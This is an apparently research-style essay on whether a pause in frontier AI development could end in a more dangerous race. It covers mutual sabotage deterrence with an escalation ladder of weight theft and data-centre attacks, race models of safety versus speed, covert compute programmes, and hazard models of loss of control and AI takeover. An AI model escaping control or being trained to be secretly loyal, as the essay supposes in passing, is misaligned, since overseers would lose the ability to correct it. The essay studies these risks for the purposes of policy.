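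The fear of a decisive advantage could make all the other conditions worse. To illustrate it, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer making 10,000 copies of an AI that does research 100 times as fast as a person, then letting the copies design their successors. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Rendall and colleagues worry that advanced AI might leave an enemy unable to retaliate, either by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building a missile defence without gaps.

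Some analysts doubt this. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Others expect spies to erase any advantage quickly. But a government that believes the danger is real may attack even if it is wrong.

Hendrycks and colleagues want to use this fear to keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If a state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds. They would have reason to do so even if they expected the project to fail, because the AI might escape control and threaten everyone. A state that expects this response is deterred from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the great powers already deter each other in this way,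 without any treaty.

They describe the possible attacks as a ladder:

1. Spies read the developer's messages and enter its premises.
2. Saboteurs secretly steal model weights, spoil training runs or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres and power plants, or delete code.
4. Armed forces strike data centres or the plants that supply them.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

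Defence against all this would be difficult. Burying a large data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. They also want states to build data centres far from cities, tell each other what each step of escalation means, and let inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. They think a moratorium would fail without the threat of force, because armies want the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of secret work.

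A simple calculation shows when a state would carry out the threat. Let q be the probability that a rival's project will give it a decisive advantage, s the chance that sabotage prevents this, L the loss if nothing does, and E the expected cost of the attack, including retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile if

q × s × L > E

With invented values of 100 for L, 20 for E and one half for s, the state attacks once q is above 40 percent. If the rival is burying its data centres and s will soon fall to one fifth, sabotage will then no longer be worthwhile at any value of q. A state that puts q at 35 percent and expects it to rise may therefore attack now, before s falls.

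### Criticisms of sabotage as a deterrent

RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr questioned the comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state attacks first to stop a rival from acquiring a capability. Friedman points out that Plan A's exposed data centres, unlike some nuclear forces, could not survive a surprise attack and be used to retaliate.

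Deterrence also depends on seeing what the other side is doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this is harder than the proposal assumes. A state that watches for huge data centres may miss a better algorithm, or mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of those capabilities are imprecise. They add that a country hit by a secret cyberattack could enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were compromised, so that both sides expected to win.

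Even successful sabotage may delay a project by only a few weeks if its owner has kept copies of the weights elsewhere. The sabotaged country may also prefer to join the race, as Davidson argues about the destruction of data centres in Plan A. The proposal does answer one objection to pauses, because it gives governments a possible response to a cheat before they have built a full inspection system. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and want states to use it to improve inspection.

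A working pause would probably make such deterrence more stable. Any large training run would break the rules, so states would know what to look for, and inspectors could correct some of their mistakes. When the pause ends, large runs become legal again, so detecting one no longer shows that a state is breaking the rules. Progress is also faster after a long pause, which leaves little time to start with a protest and escalate gradually, so a frightened government might start with a missile strike.

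Faster research would, however, make minor sabotage a stronger threat. When research runs four times as fast, a month's interruption loses the builder as much progress as four months would have before. I would not expect this to outweigh the loss of time and of a clear line, unless the rivals replaced the old line with a new one, such as a common ceiling that rose in steps. Otherwise a restart seems more likely to destabilize deterrence by sabotage than to stabilize it.

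### Could a later race be milder?

A pause could also leave the rivals better able to manage a race than they are today. Their inspectors would have spent months or years in one another's countries, visiting data centres and learning what normal work looks like. Some inspections could continue after the restart, perhaps with the help of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems to examine a site's code and report only whether the site is building a forbidden model. This would protect the owner's secrets better than a human inspector could. Rendall and colleagues think advanced AI might also help states monitor arms agreements and make binding commitments.

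Officials who had handled a few false alarms together would be better prepared for a crisis than officials who had never worked together. Triolo expects an incident channel to remain useful when relations are tense, but says its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

Evidence of danger might change minds too. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Two months later, when he announced guardrails with Xi, he complained that the technology "may be too super". He said little about what changed his mind, and he could change it back. But if both governments saw the same experiment produce alarming results during a pause, with their own scientists present, neither could easily dismiss it as the other's propaganda.

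A wider American lead would also help, because the United States could spend more time on safety without losing first place. Gan calculates that if the leader pauses alone for 12 months, the global risk of catastrophe is 29 percent. If the leader had first halved the rate at which the follower learned from its work, the risk would be 25 percent. The leader could then also extend its pause to about 15 months, which would lower the risk to 18 percent.

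The model leaves out how the follower might respond to a wider lead. China would have more reason to sabotage American projects or threaten Taiwan if it had no hope of catching up than if it trailed by a few months. A wider lead makes the restarted race less dangerous only if the follower believes it will be safe after losing. The United States would have to offer China some assurance of that, such as continued inspection or a share of the benefits.

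### Two restarts

In the first scenario, a two-year pause expires on a date that everyone has known from the start, so nobody has to be blamed for ending it. Companies stock up on chips in the final months, which causes some friction, but there is no crisis over Taiwan and its factories are running. The developers are still private companies with government licences. A third country has almost reached the frontier, and it has accepted inspectors in return for chips. Under a separate agreement, inspectors stay in the largest data centres for another year. When a new American model turns out much stronger than expected, Beijing asks for the test results through the incident channel and gets them within two days. Its generals are still worried, but they can see how large the next training run is and when it will finish.

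In the other case, American inspectors discover in month 17 that China has been training in secret since month 12. On Gan's main assumptions, the secret programme needs 8.6 months to reach the frozen frontier, so it will get there in another 3.6 months. China claims that the work was safety research, accuses the Americans of doing the same, and expels the inspectors. The American president puts the country's leading AI companies under military direction, the Chinese navy begins exercises around Taiwan, and insurers stop covering ships that carry chips. The third country starts its own training run because nobody is left to enforce the rules. The hotline still works, but neither government believes the other. American research resumes with about 2.7 times its old capacity, compared with four times after the planned expiry. The compute alone would make this the slower race, but both governments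 are already choosing which data centres to attack.

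## Would a restarted race be more secret and less careful?

A government that has just expelled foreign inspectors can hide more, and it knows less about what its rival is hiding. Either side may conceal that an AI programme exists, how capable its systems are, or how safe they are, and each kind of concealment affects the race differently.

### What rivals and outsiders cannot see

Nobody can respond to a programme they have never heard of, and no outside expert can point out its mistakes. The Soviet germ weapons programme ran in secret for years. Even when no hidden programme exists, a government that suspects one may start its own.

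If rivals know that a programme exists but not how capable it is, they have to guess how close the race is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the first atomic bomb as an example. Edward Teller, a physicist on the American project, feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to allow time for more calculations and tests. The government put speed first, partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

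A company can also hide its progress from its own country. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that an AI company could keep an intelligence explosion secret even if the government had not taken over the project. People outside the company would then have no say in some very important decisions. This secrecy would matter more after a restart. If a company releases each model two months after training it, it would make about seven months' worth of ordinary progress in those two months after a 24-month pause, according to Gan's formula for a restart.

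Companies have less excuse for hiding how safe their systems are. A rival gains little speed from learning how a company tests its models, although a detailed list of weaknesses would help attackers. But a company has a commercial reason to hide bad test results. This kind of secrecy may harm restraint the most, because a company that spends time on precautions wants to know that its competitors are doing the same, and a regulator cannot enforce a safety standard without seeing whether companies meet it.

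### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which a race can be less safe when everyone knows how strong everyone else is.

Each team in the model has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Here e measures enmity, and when it is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

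Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. The follower can win only if its safety level is lower than the leader's by more than Δ, so its AI would succeed with a probability of at most s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). It therefore stays out of the way if

s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e

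The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition. With e at 1 and a gap of 0.3, the leader sets its safety at 0.3, and the probability of disaster is 70 percent. With a gap of 1 or more, it can be completely safe. If the teams are level, neither takes any precautions.

If two teams each know only their own capability and e is 1, each sets its safety at half its capability, up to the maximum of 1. Two teams with a capability of 1 would each choose 0.5, so the probability of disaster would be 50 percent. If they found out that they were level, it would rise to 100 percent. But with capabilities of 1.4 and 0.4, knowing the gap would make them safer, because the leader would raise its safety from 0.7 to 1.

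The next table puts a few values into the model's formulas and gives the average probability of disaster over all possible capabilities.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
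| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The first two races are more dangerous when competitors know everyone's capability than when they know only their own, but the third is safer. In the third race, lower enmity lets the leader be equally safe with half as large a gap.

These averages assume that chance decides the gap between the teams. A pause would tend to narrow that gap, and Plan A would deliberately close it between the United States and China. If the agreement then failed and both countries knew they were level, the model would predict the most dangerous race possible.

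### How much does luck matter?

Emery-Xu and colleagues object that the team with the highest score always wins in this model, even if its lead is tiny. Real research involves luck. They study two states and make the chance of winning depend on the size of the lead:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × lead in score))

The score is again capability minus safety, and the parameter β measures how decisive the race is. At β = 0 the race is a coin toss. As β grows, the model approaches the older one, where the higher score always wins.

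When two states know that they are equally capable, and e is 1, the formulas give a safety level of 2/β, or 1 if β is below 2. The table compares this pair with two states that know their capabilities differ by 1.

| Decisiveness (β) | Chance that a 0.3 lead in score wins | Probability of disaster, equal states | Probability of disaster, gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 0% | 8% |
| 4 | 77% | 50% | 15% |
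| 10 | 95% | 80% | 18% |

When decisiveness is low, equal states can be careful because cutting corners gains them little. A gap between them then makes the race slightly more dangerous, since the weaker state takes more risks and still wins about one time in five. When decisiveness is high, equal states give up most of their precautions, while a large gap makes the race much safer.

The paper's main result is that a race is usually safer when capabilities are public knowledge than when they are private. States that discover a large gap compete less, and this benefit usually outweighs the danger of states discovering that they are closely matched. The exception is when decisiveness is high, meaning that a small lead is worth a great deal.

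Whether openness about capabilities would help at a restart depends partly on how predictable AI research is at that point. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology improves on an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers are still searching for an idea that works. Companies that resumed training with familiar methods and more chips would be in the first situation. Luck would matter more if the pause had left them with many promising methods that nobody had tried at scale.

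The race also becomes more dangerous if the loser's work can cause a disaster, which seems likely for AI. A company in second place could also lose control of its AI, so, as in Gan's model, no company gets the full benefit of its own caution.

### Why the models do not make secrecy safe

The zeros in the first table are for teams that do not know even their own capability. A company cannot reach that state by keeping secrets, because it knows what it has built. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this kind of ignorance, since they knew their resources but not how hard it would be to build AI. Companies that can forecast the results of their next training run know much more. For them, secrecy would only move the race from the last column to the one before it, which does not always reduce the danger.

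Both models also assume that each team knows how many rivals it has and how capable they are likely to be, and so can work out how much safety they will choose. In a real race with hidden programmes, teams would have to guess all of this. A government that overestimated its rival might give up precautions to win when it was already far ahead.

These models also leave out regulators, outside researchers, customers and anyone else who could stop a careless team, so secrecy in the models cannot do harm by keeping such people uninformed. The teams also cannot agree to be careful. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could prevent a race to the bottom when the danger is high, and note that secrecy may make it harder to build the trust such agreements need.

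The models support, at most, secrecy about capability combined with openness about safety. This is hard because many safety tests also measure capability. For example, a test of whether an AI system could help someone build a biological weapon also reveals the system's capability in biology.

### How much compute could a covert programme hold?

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project expects the two governments to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips under Plan A. If China ran a hidden programme on the remaining 1.5 percent of its compute, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

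In the scenario's covert branch, the secret programme has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of compute. That is 0.25 percent of the world's total of about 200 million at the start of 2029. (The 1.5 percent figure is a share of one country's chips.) The project also estimates that a covert programme would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the agreement. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the programme would do research about five and a half times more slowly than those companies did.

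The project gives such a programme about a 10 percent chance of secretly building AI that surpasses top human experts before 2040. It considers the collapse or serious weakening of the agreement nearly five times as likely.

Past chip smuggling is a reason for some caution about the 98.5 percent. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The middle estimate of 660,000 was about a third of China's compute, and more than the scenario's covert programme would have. But the smugglers were evading American officials. Under Plan A the Chinese government would be expected to help find the chips, and the American government would have far better access than it does now.

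A small covert programme could matter more at the restart than during the pause. It might not have enough chips to build a much stronger AI, but it could discover better methods. When the pause ended, its government could use those methods in its large, legal data centres. The rival would know roughly how many chips those data centres had, but could badly underestimate the AI they were about to produce.

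### The case for open research

Plan A proposes to address most of these dangers by publishing nearly all AI research immediately, including code and experimental results. Model weights and part of the training data would stay secret. The AI Futures Project gives several reasons. At present, a government that wants to judge a dangerous new method has to rely on a few officials and on employees of the companies it regulates. If the research were public, academics and rival companies could look for mistakes, and many more people could do safety research on the latest models. Companies and governments would also find it harder to train a model to be secretly loyal to them. Openness would remove much of the reason to race, as it does in Gan's model of three companies.

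The main drawback of openness is that covert programmes could read the research too. The project very roughly estimates that about 67 percent of progress in methods would leak to them under full openness. The figure would fall to 47 percent if researchers worked inside guarded sites and published only approved reports, and to 14 percent if they could not leave or communicate freely. The project still prefers openness because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert programmes. It hopes to limit the damage by slowing the search for new methods, so that there is less to leak.

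The project admits that companies might avoid safety tests whose public results would embarrass them, and that leading companies and much of the American government would probably oppose the policy. One critic argued that being first would still bring an advantage, and that people could use the published methods to make existing open-weight models dangerous.

If the agreement failed after years of open research, many companies would have the same methods, and they would all know they were nearly level. If they then stopped publishing and raced, they would be in the worst case of Armstrong and colleagues' model. Openness during a pause could therefore make the restart more dangerous unless companies kept publishing afterwards. A government that expected the agreement to collapse would have a reason to prefer guarded sites, even if they somewhat reduced public oversight.

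### Would standards fall?

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, explained why he had mixed feelings about campaigning for a pause. He is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He thought that if people built transformative AI soon, the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similar, was between 10 and 90 percent. If everyone had shared his views, he would have wanted a worldwide pause that also covered better methods and the production of more AI chips. But he thought campaigners might get a much weaker pause, which could end badly.

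He feared that badly designed rules would rely on developers' honesty. Developers who worried about the risks might stop working on AI, while others looked for loopholes and kept going. By the restart, those who worried least would make up a larger share of the people building AI. Some of the careful ones might have spent the pause on safety research, but they would be less useful if companies had replaced them and no longer asked for their advice.

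He also feared that a pause would damage the credibility of the people who had called for it. If nothing terrible happened, the public might conclude that they had "cried wolf", because a pause that prevents a disaster looks much the same from outside as one that was never needed. After Asilomar, the American government relaxed its genetic engineering rules because there had been no accidents, which seems to have been reasonable. But with AI, the absence of accidents with frozen models would be little evidence that the stronger models companies trained after the restart were safe.

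Karnofsky also expected people who wanted to restart to seize on protective measures that looked good but were too weak. The AI Futures Project has a similar worry about Plan A. In its examples of how the plan could fail, inspectors find the evidence but regulators defer to the companies, or leaders approve a flawed safety case because they want the project to succeed. The pressure to restart would be strongest after a long pause, when companies had paid for years of idle chips and politicians had promised that the wait would end. In 2026 the companies themselves decided whether they had done enough to resume.

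*Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states use a risky technology before they have learned to control it. In the model, a state that is behind usually waits until it has caught up with the leader, unless the two are bitter rivals and the weaker state is fairly capable. A pause that lets a weaker state catch up could remove its reason to wait, even if it is no more hostile than before.

Karnofsky would probably have welcomed some partial pauses, such as an American law, with broad public support, that limited training runs until there was a convincing way to bound the risks. He would have accepted weak enforcement at first and no limits on hardware. He opposed a pause by executive order that the next president was likely to cancel, with patchy enforcement and no effect on chips or methods. He held both views with little confidence, but together they suggest that he cared a great deal about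 whether a pause would last.

### Anthropic's abandoned promise

In 2023, Karnofsky favored a compromise in which companies would say in advance what would make them stop. People who disagreed about the size of the risks might still agree on those conditions. Anthropic had such a policy and promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

A new version of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The policy relies instead on published plans for safety work and reports on the risks of Anthropic's models.

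This is evidence for Karnofsky's worry about weak standards, because Anthropic took the risks seriously and still dropped a commitment when keeping it might have become expensive. It doesn't prove that Anthropic became less careful, since the company paused some training that summer and delayed its next model in the winter, even though it no longer had to. But outsiders now have less basis for objecting if it doesn't pause or delay next time.

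The new condition would be a particular problem after a long pause. If several companies restarted close together, none would have a significant lead, so under a policy like Anthropic's, none would have to stop again even if its safeguards were inadequate. The companies would need a common rule or a new agreement just when trust between them might be at its lowest.

### What a pause could leave behind

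A pause could also leave companies with better ways to make AI safe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety a team adds reduces its speed by one unit. If research during a pause halved that loss of speed, the effect would be the same as doubling μ. In the first row of the earlier table, the probability of disaster would fall from 42 to 23 percent when all teams knew each other's capabilities, and from 33 to 8 percent when each team knew only its own.

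In that model, reducing how much safety work slows teams down doesn't make them safer if they know they are exactly level, because a team can still win by sacrificing a tiny amount of safety. It can help level rivals when luck also affects who wins. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' version, halving the slowdown has the same effect as halving β. For equal states with β at 4, this cuts the probability of disaster from 50 percent to zero. With β at 10, the probability falls only from 80 to 60 percent. The figures are artificial, but they suggest that a pause should produce safety methods that companies can use without losing much time.

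Gains in safety staff and tests may not last as long as gains in methods. Companies could hire many safety researchers during a pause, then move them to capability work on the day of the restart. A test that no frozen model has passed may become useless within weeks of the first new model. Tests that take two months could also fall behind if companies made seven months of ordinary progress in that time. Staff who worked for a regulator or an independent institute would be harder to move, and they could prepare tests for models much more capable than the frozen ones.

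A law can set a minimum that every company must meet, so that none gains by going below it. In the simple model, a rule that forced every team to keep s at 0.9 or higher would limit the probability of disaster to 10 percent, whatever the teams knew about one another. A government would have to check compliance, and the law would have to stay in force after the pause, when companies would have the strongest reason to break it.

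Inspection equipment could help with the checking. *Verification for International AI Governance* says that rules on AI work in data centres could be verified within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme would install special-purpose devices in data centres and build a separate facility, checked by both sides, where computers could analyse sensitive information without revealing it. If that facility stayed open after a restart, a company could use it to show that it had done the required safety tests without disclosing its methods to a competitor. But like inspections, the facility would need an agreement that outlasted the pause.

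## Is a pause that ends in a race worse than a race that never stopped?

Hurried research, weaker standards and hostile governments could all make a restarted race more dangerous than the race before it, but that does not show that the pause was a mistake. Without the pause, the same rivals would have passed through the same levels of capability earlier, knowing less about how to make AI safe. To compare the two fairly, we should count the total chance of catastrophe with and without the pause, from the day it would begin until the end of the takeoff period. That includes anything that goes wrong during the pause.

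Gan makes this comparison in numbers, where a catastrophe means a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI.

### How the danger adds up

Gan writes the hazard, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe if none has happened yet, as

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is again the capability of the best AI. In the model, danger comes from using an AI of that capability, h(F), and from stepping up to a stronger one, k(F). S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers at every later level of capability.

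A delay therefore lets developers reach each level of capability knowing more, but it also adds risk because they spend longer there. The added risk is small at the start of the takeoff period, when using the best AI carries a risk of about 0.2 percent a month. Halfway up the capability scale, the risk is about 5 percent a month by the same calculation. Gan puts three quarters of the total danger of an uninterrupted takeoff in the second half of the scale, which the leader covers in about three months.

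When two countries race at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months at the start and moves its idle research chips to safety work, the chance is 29 percent. If both countries pause for those 12 months, it is 27 percent. Whether the follower pauses makes little difference in the first year because it would spend that year catching up, at levels of capability that Gan treats as safe. But a mutual pause can continue after the twelfth month, when the follower would otherwise overtake the leader. A mutual pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 percent, and one of 48 months lowers it to 1.5 percent.

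These figures depend on what happens after one country wins. Gan assumes that the danger ends for both countries once one of them reaches the top of the scale, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to stop the other's from doing harm. If the loser instead carries on until it also reaches the top, the risk is 79 percent after a 24-month mutual pause, compared with 99 percent for a race. The pause still lowers the risk, but by 20 percentage points instead of 73.

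| What the countries do | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if both go on to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| The leader obeys a monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |
| The leader uses only older AI for its research | 87% | 97% |
| The leader spends 5% of its compute on capability and 25% on safety | 41% | 86% |

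The last column is bleak mainly because the follower does safety research at half the leader's rate. If the follower worked at the leader's ordinary rate, the 94 percent in the second row would fall to 62 percent. If it kept its slower rate but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the figure would fall to 47 percent. A leader that expects its rival to finish too therefore has good reason to share what it learns about safety.

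### How a domestic limit can raise the world's risk

Two of the policies in the table are worse than doing nothing when a follower is racing behind the leader. If the leader had no rival, a monthly ceiling on risk would lower its chance of catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and using only older AI for research would lower it to 68 percent. With a follower, the ceiling raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent, and the older-AI rule raises it to 87 percent.

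This happens because both rules slow the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff period, so the follower almost catches up. Two countries then have extremely capable AI for months, and one of them has done much less safety research. The follower accounts for 13 percentage points of the risk in an open race, but 47 under the ceiling.

Fixed limits on research compute spread the delay over the whole period and do better. A pause at the start does better still, because all the delay comes when using AI is least dangerous.

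### How much worse would the restarted race have to be?

At the ordinary rate, a month of safety research adds 0.086 to S. Twelve months add 1.03, which multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by e^(−1.03), or 0.36, dividing it by about 2.8. If we ignore danger during the pause itself, a restarted race would have to be more than 2.8 times as dangerous at each level to cancel the benefit.

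This arithmetic is illustrative, and nobody has measured the 2.8 figure. Gan chose the rate of learning so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The 40 percent is the AI Futures Project's judgement about a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The model cannot show that people would learn enough during a pause to make it worthwhile, because Gan assumed roughly how much they would learn.

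The 2.8 also leaves out the growth of compute. After a 12-month pause, the leader would get through the takeoff period in about 11 months instead of 18, so it would have only about five months more for safety research than if it had never paused. But the leader can do more safety research than usual during the pause, because its research chips are idle. In Gan's model, moving them all to safety work makes learning a little over twice as fast.

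The next table applies Gan's equations to a single leader with no rival. The last column includes the danger during the pause.

| 12-month pause at the start | Risk of catastrophe | How many times as dangerous the restarted race must be to cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 75% | – |
| Ordinary safety research, compute does not grow | 40% | 2.8 |
| Ordinary safety research, compute grows | 52% | 1.9 |
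| Idle chips do safety research, compute grows | 20% | 6.4 |

The case for pausing thus depends heavily on how the companies spend the time. With compute growing, the year has to teach them at least as much as four and a half months of ordinary safety research. If it teaches them less, the pause increases the risk even before anyone allows for worse politics. Nora Belrose's claim that safety researchers learn little from old models matters here, because if she is right, a pause could fall short of that minimum. (The earlier result, in which a pause helped slightly even though safety research achieved nothing, assumed that such research was useless after the restart too. A shorter takeoff period then sacrifices nothing of value.)

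Gan's equation assumes that the danger of a step depends on its size and not on how fast companies take it, so it also understates the case against pausing. If taking a step twice as fast made it twice as dangerous overall, the 52 percent in the table would become 59, and the 20 percent would become 24. On these numbers, speed alone does not overturn the result for a one-year pause.

Long pauses are harder to judge. Gan assumes that researchers keep learning at the same rate however long the AI has been frozen, so five years of ordinary safety research would divide the danger by about 175. Researchers would probably learn less from the fifth year with the same AI than from the first. Compute would also keep growing unless governments stopped it. Pauses remove less risk if AI develops more slowly. With a takeoff period of 36 months, a two-year mutual pause leaves a 26 percent risk of catastrophe,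 compared with 7 percent for a faster takeoff.

### What if the pause collapses?

The equation has no term for politics. A government that has just caught its rival cheating faces the same hazard as one whose pause expired on schedule. To allow for the difference, let c be the chance that the pause collapses. The total risk with a pause is then

(1 − c) × risk after a planned ending + c × risk after a collapse

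We can use the AI Futures Project's estimate of 48 percent for c. This is a severe assumption, because the estimate covers ten years and includes agreements that survive in a badly weakened form. The first row below uses Gan's figures for a race and a 24-month mutual pause. In the second row, the 28 percent is the risk from a race in Gan's milder scenario. In the third, the 10 percent is Tom Davidson's example of a low risk. The 2 and 1 percent figures are invented.

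| Risk if nobody pauses | Risk after a planned ending | Pausing is worse if the risk after a collapse exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7% | Never |
| 28% | 2% | 56% |
| 10% | 1% | 20% |

If someone thinks the current race will probably end in catastrophe, a pause is worth trying even if it has a 50 percent chance of collapsing, because a collapse can hardly make things worse. But for someone who puts the risk at 10 percent, a collapse that doubles it is enough to make the pause a mistake. So two people can agree about everything that might happen at the restart and still disagree about the pause, because they disagree about how dangerous the current race is.

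The total chance of catastrophe also doesn't account for who wins the race. In an essay for Forethought, Davidson warns that Plan A would bring China nearly level with the United States in compute and fully level in methods. If the agreement then collapsed, China would have a much better chance of winning than it has now. Even if the two countries destroyed each other's data centres, China would keep the published methods and probably the latest chip technology. Davidson fears that a Chinese victory could put the world under one dictator. He still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

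### Plan A or Plan S?

The AI Futures Project argues for a planned restart mainly because agreements end. Astral Codex Ten notes that the START treaties lasted a few decades and the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. If governments do nothing during the pause, the race will start again from the same position, so they should decide what they want from the agreement and get it within a decade or two.

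The blog gives two further reasons not to wait too long. First, training gets cheaper. An AI that takes a data centre the size of a city to train today may later take only the kind of computer a university owns. Inspectors could not find every such computer, so no government could be sure that its rival was keeping the agreement. Second, AI might help prevent nuclear war or engineered pandemics. As safety research makes AI less dangerous, those threats make up a larger share of the total risk, and at some point further delay would lead to more deaths than it prevents. In the blog's view, this second reason allows for decades of delay but not centuries.

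One of the plan's writers puts the chance that the agreement collapses or becomes badly impaired within five years at 35 to 40 percent, with a wide margin of error. Combined with the project's figure of 48 percent over ten years, this implies that an agreement that survived its first five years would have a 13 to 20 percent chance of failing in the next five. The project therefore seems to think the early years are the most dangerous. The same writer suspects that better AI would help stabilise the agreement, for instance by improving inspection technology, but admits that it could also destabilise it.

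If the agreement fails after three years, people under Plan A would have had three years of help from steadily improving AI, including with safety research. Under Plan S, the full stop, they would have gained the same three years, but with much less useful work from AI. In Gan's terms, the writer believes that safety research becomes more productive as F rises. Gan's model holds that productivity constant, so it is no evidence for or against this belief.

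The project concedes that people should prefer Plan S, a full stop, if they expect the agreement to be stable and think stronger AI would either add little to safety research or be too dangerous to use for it. The writer quoted above calls Plan S a big improvement on the present race. Plan S is also simpler to start. Plan A could lead to catastrophe if regulators misjudged a model and let companies advance too quickly. A full stop rules out that mistake for as long as it lasts.

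Plan A and the writer's preferred version of Plan S both pause AI progress temporarily. Plan A begins with a halt of about a year while the governments negotiate. This version of Plan S would stop progress for at least three to five years, then let it resume more slowly than in Plan A. Even if the agreement were very unlikely to fail, the writer would want to reach superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years, because of covert projects and dangers unrelated to AI.

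Supporters of a full stop reply that it is much easier to carry out. Its rule is that nobody trains new AI until there is a very strong consensus that doing so is a good idea. Under Plan A, regulators would have to keep judging, for years and for dozens of companies, whether each system was safe enough. One supporter thinks nobody yet knows how to write regulations that separate good safety cases from bad ones, and would want several years without new models to break the companies' momentum and get people used to treating each training run as dangerous.

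Another supporter argues that AI would not speed up safety research enough to justify the risk, because the tasks AI does well are not the ones that hold the field back. This supporter also argues that Plan A weakens the agreement it depends on, because "no stronger AI" is an obvious place to stop, and governments that move past it have no equally obvious place to stop next.

A full stop would still leave companies with their chips, and so with an overhang. In one online discussion, a reader proposed removing the overhang by destroying many of the existing chips, along with the chip factories and the machines used to equip them. A restart would then take years, and everyone could see the factories going up. A member of the project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that if nearly all chips were gone, a covert programme with 100,000 of them would have a large advantage,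 whereas under Plan A it would be tiny compared with the legal data centres.

Neither plan is likely to be adopted soon. The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040 Plan A*, calls its plan "plausible enough to aim for", but Friedman reports that its individual authors give it only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, predicts that fairly competent governments would do something broadly similar. If a simple halt is easier to agree on than Plan A, that advantage could matter more than which plan would work better once in force.

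### A halt until AI is safe

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, has published a detailed proposal for a halt with no end date, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that developers are not on track to solve alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) before they build superintelligence. They consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable, and note that nuclear regulators guard against far smaller risks.

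The proposed agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ calculations, which is less than DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The United States and China would lead the coalition and press other countries to join, because a pause by those two alone might give them only a couple of years before someone else caught up.

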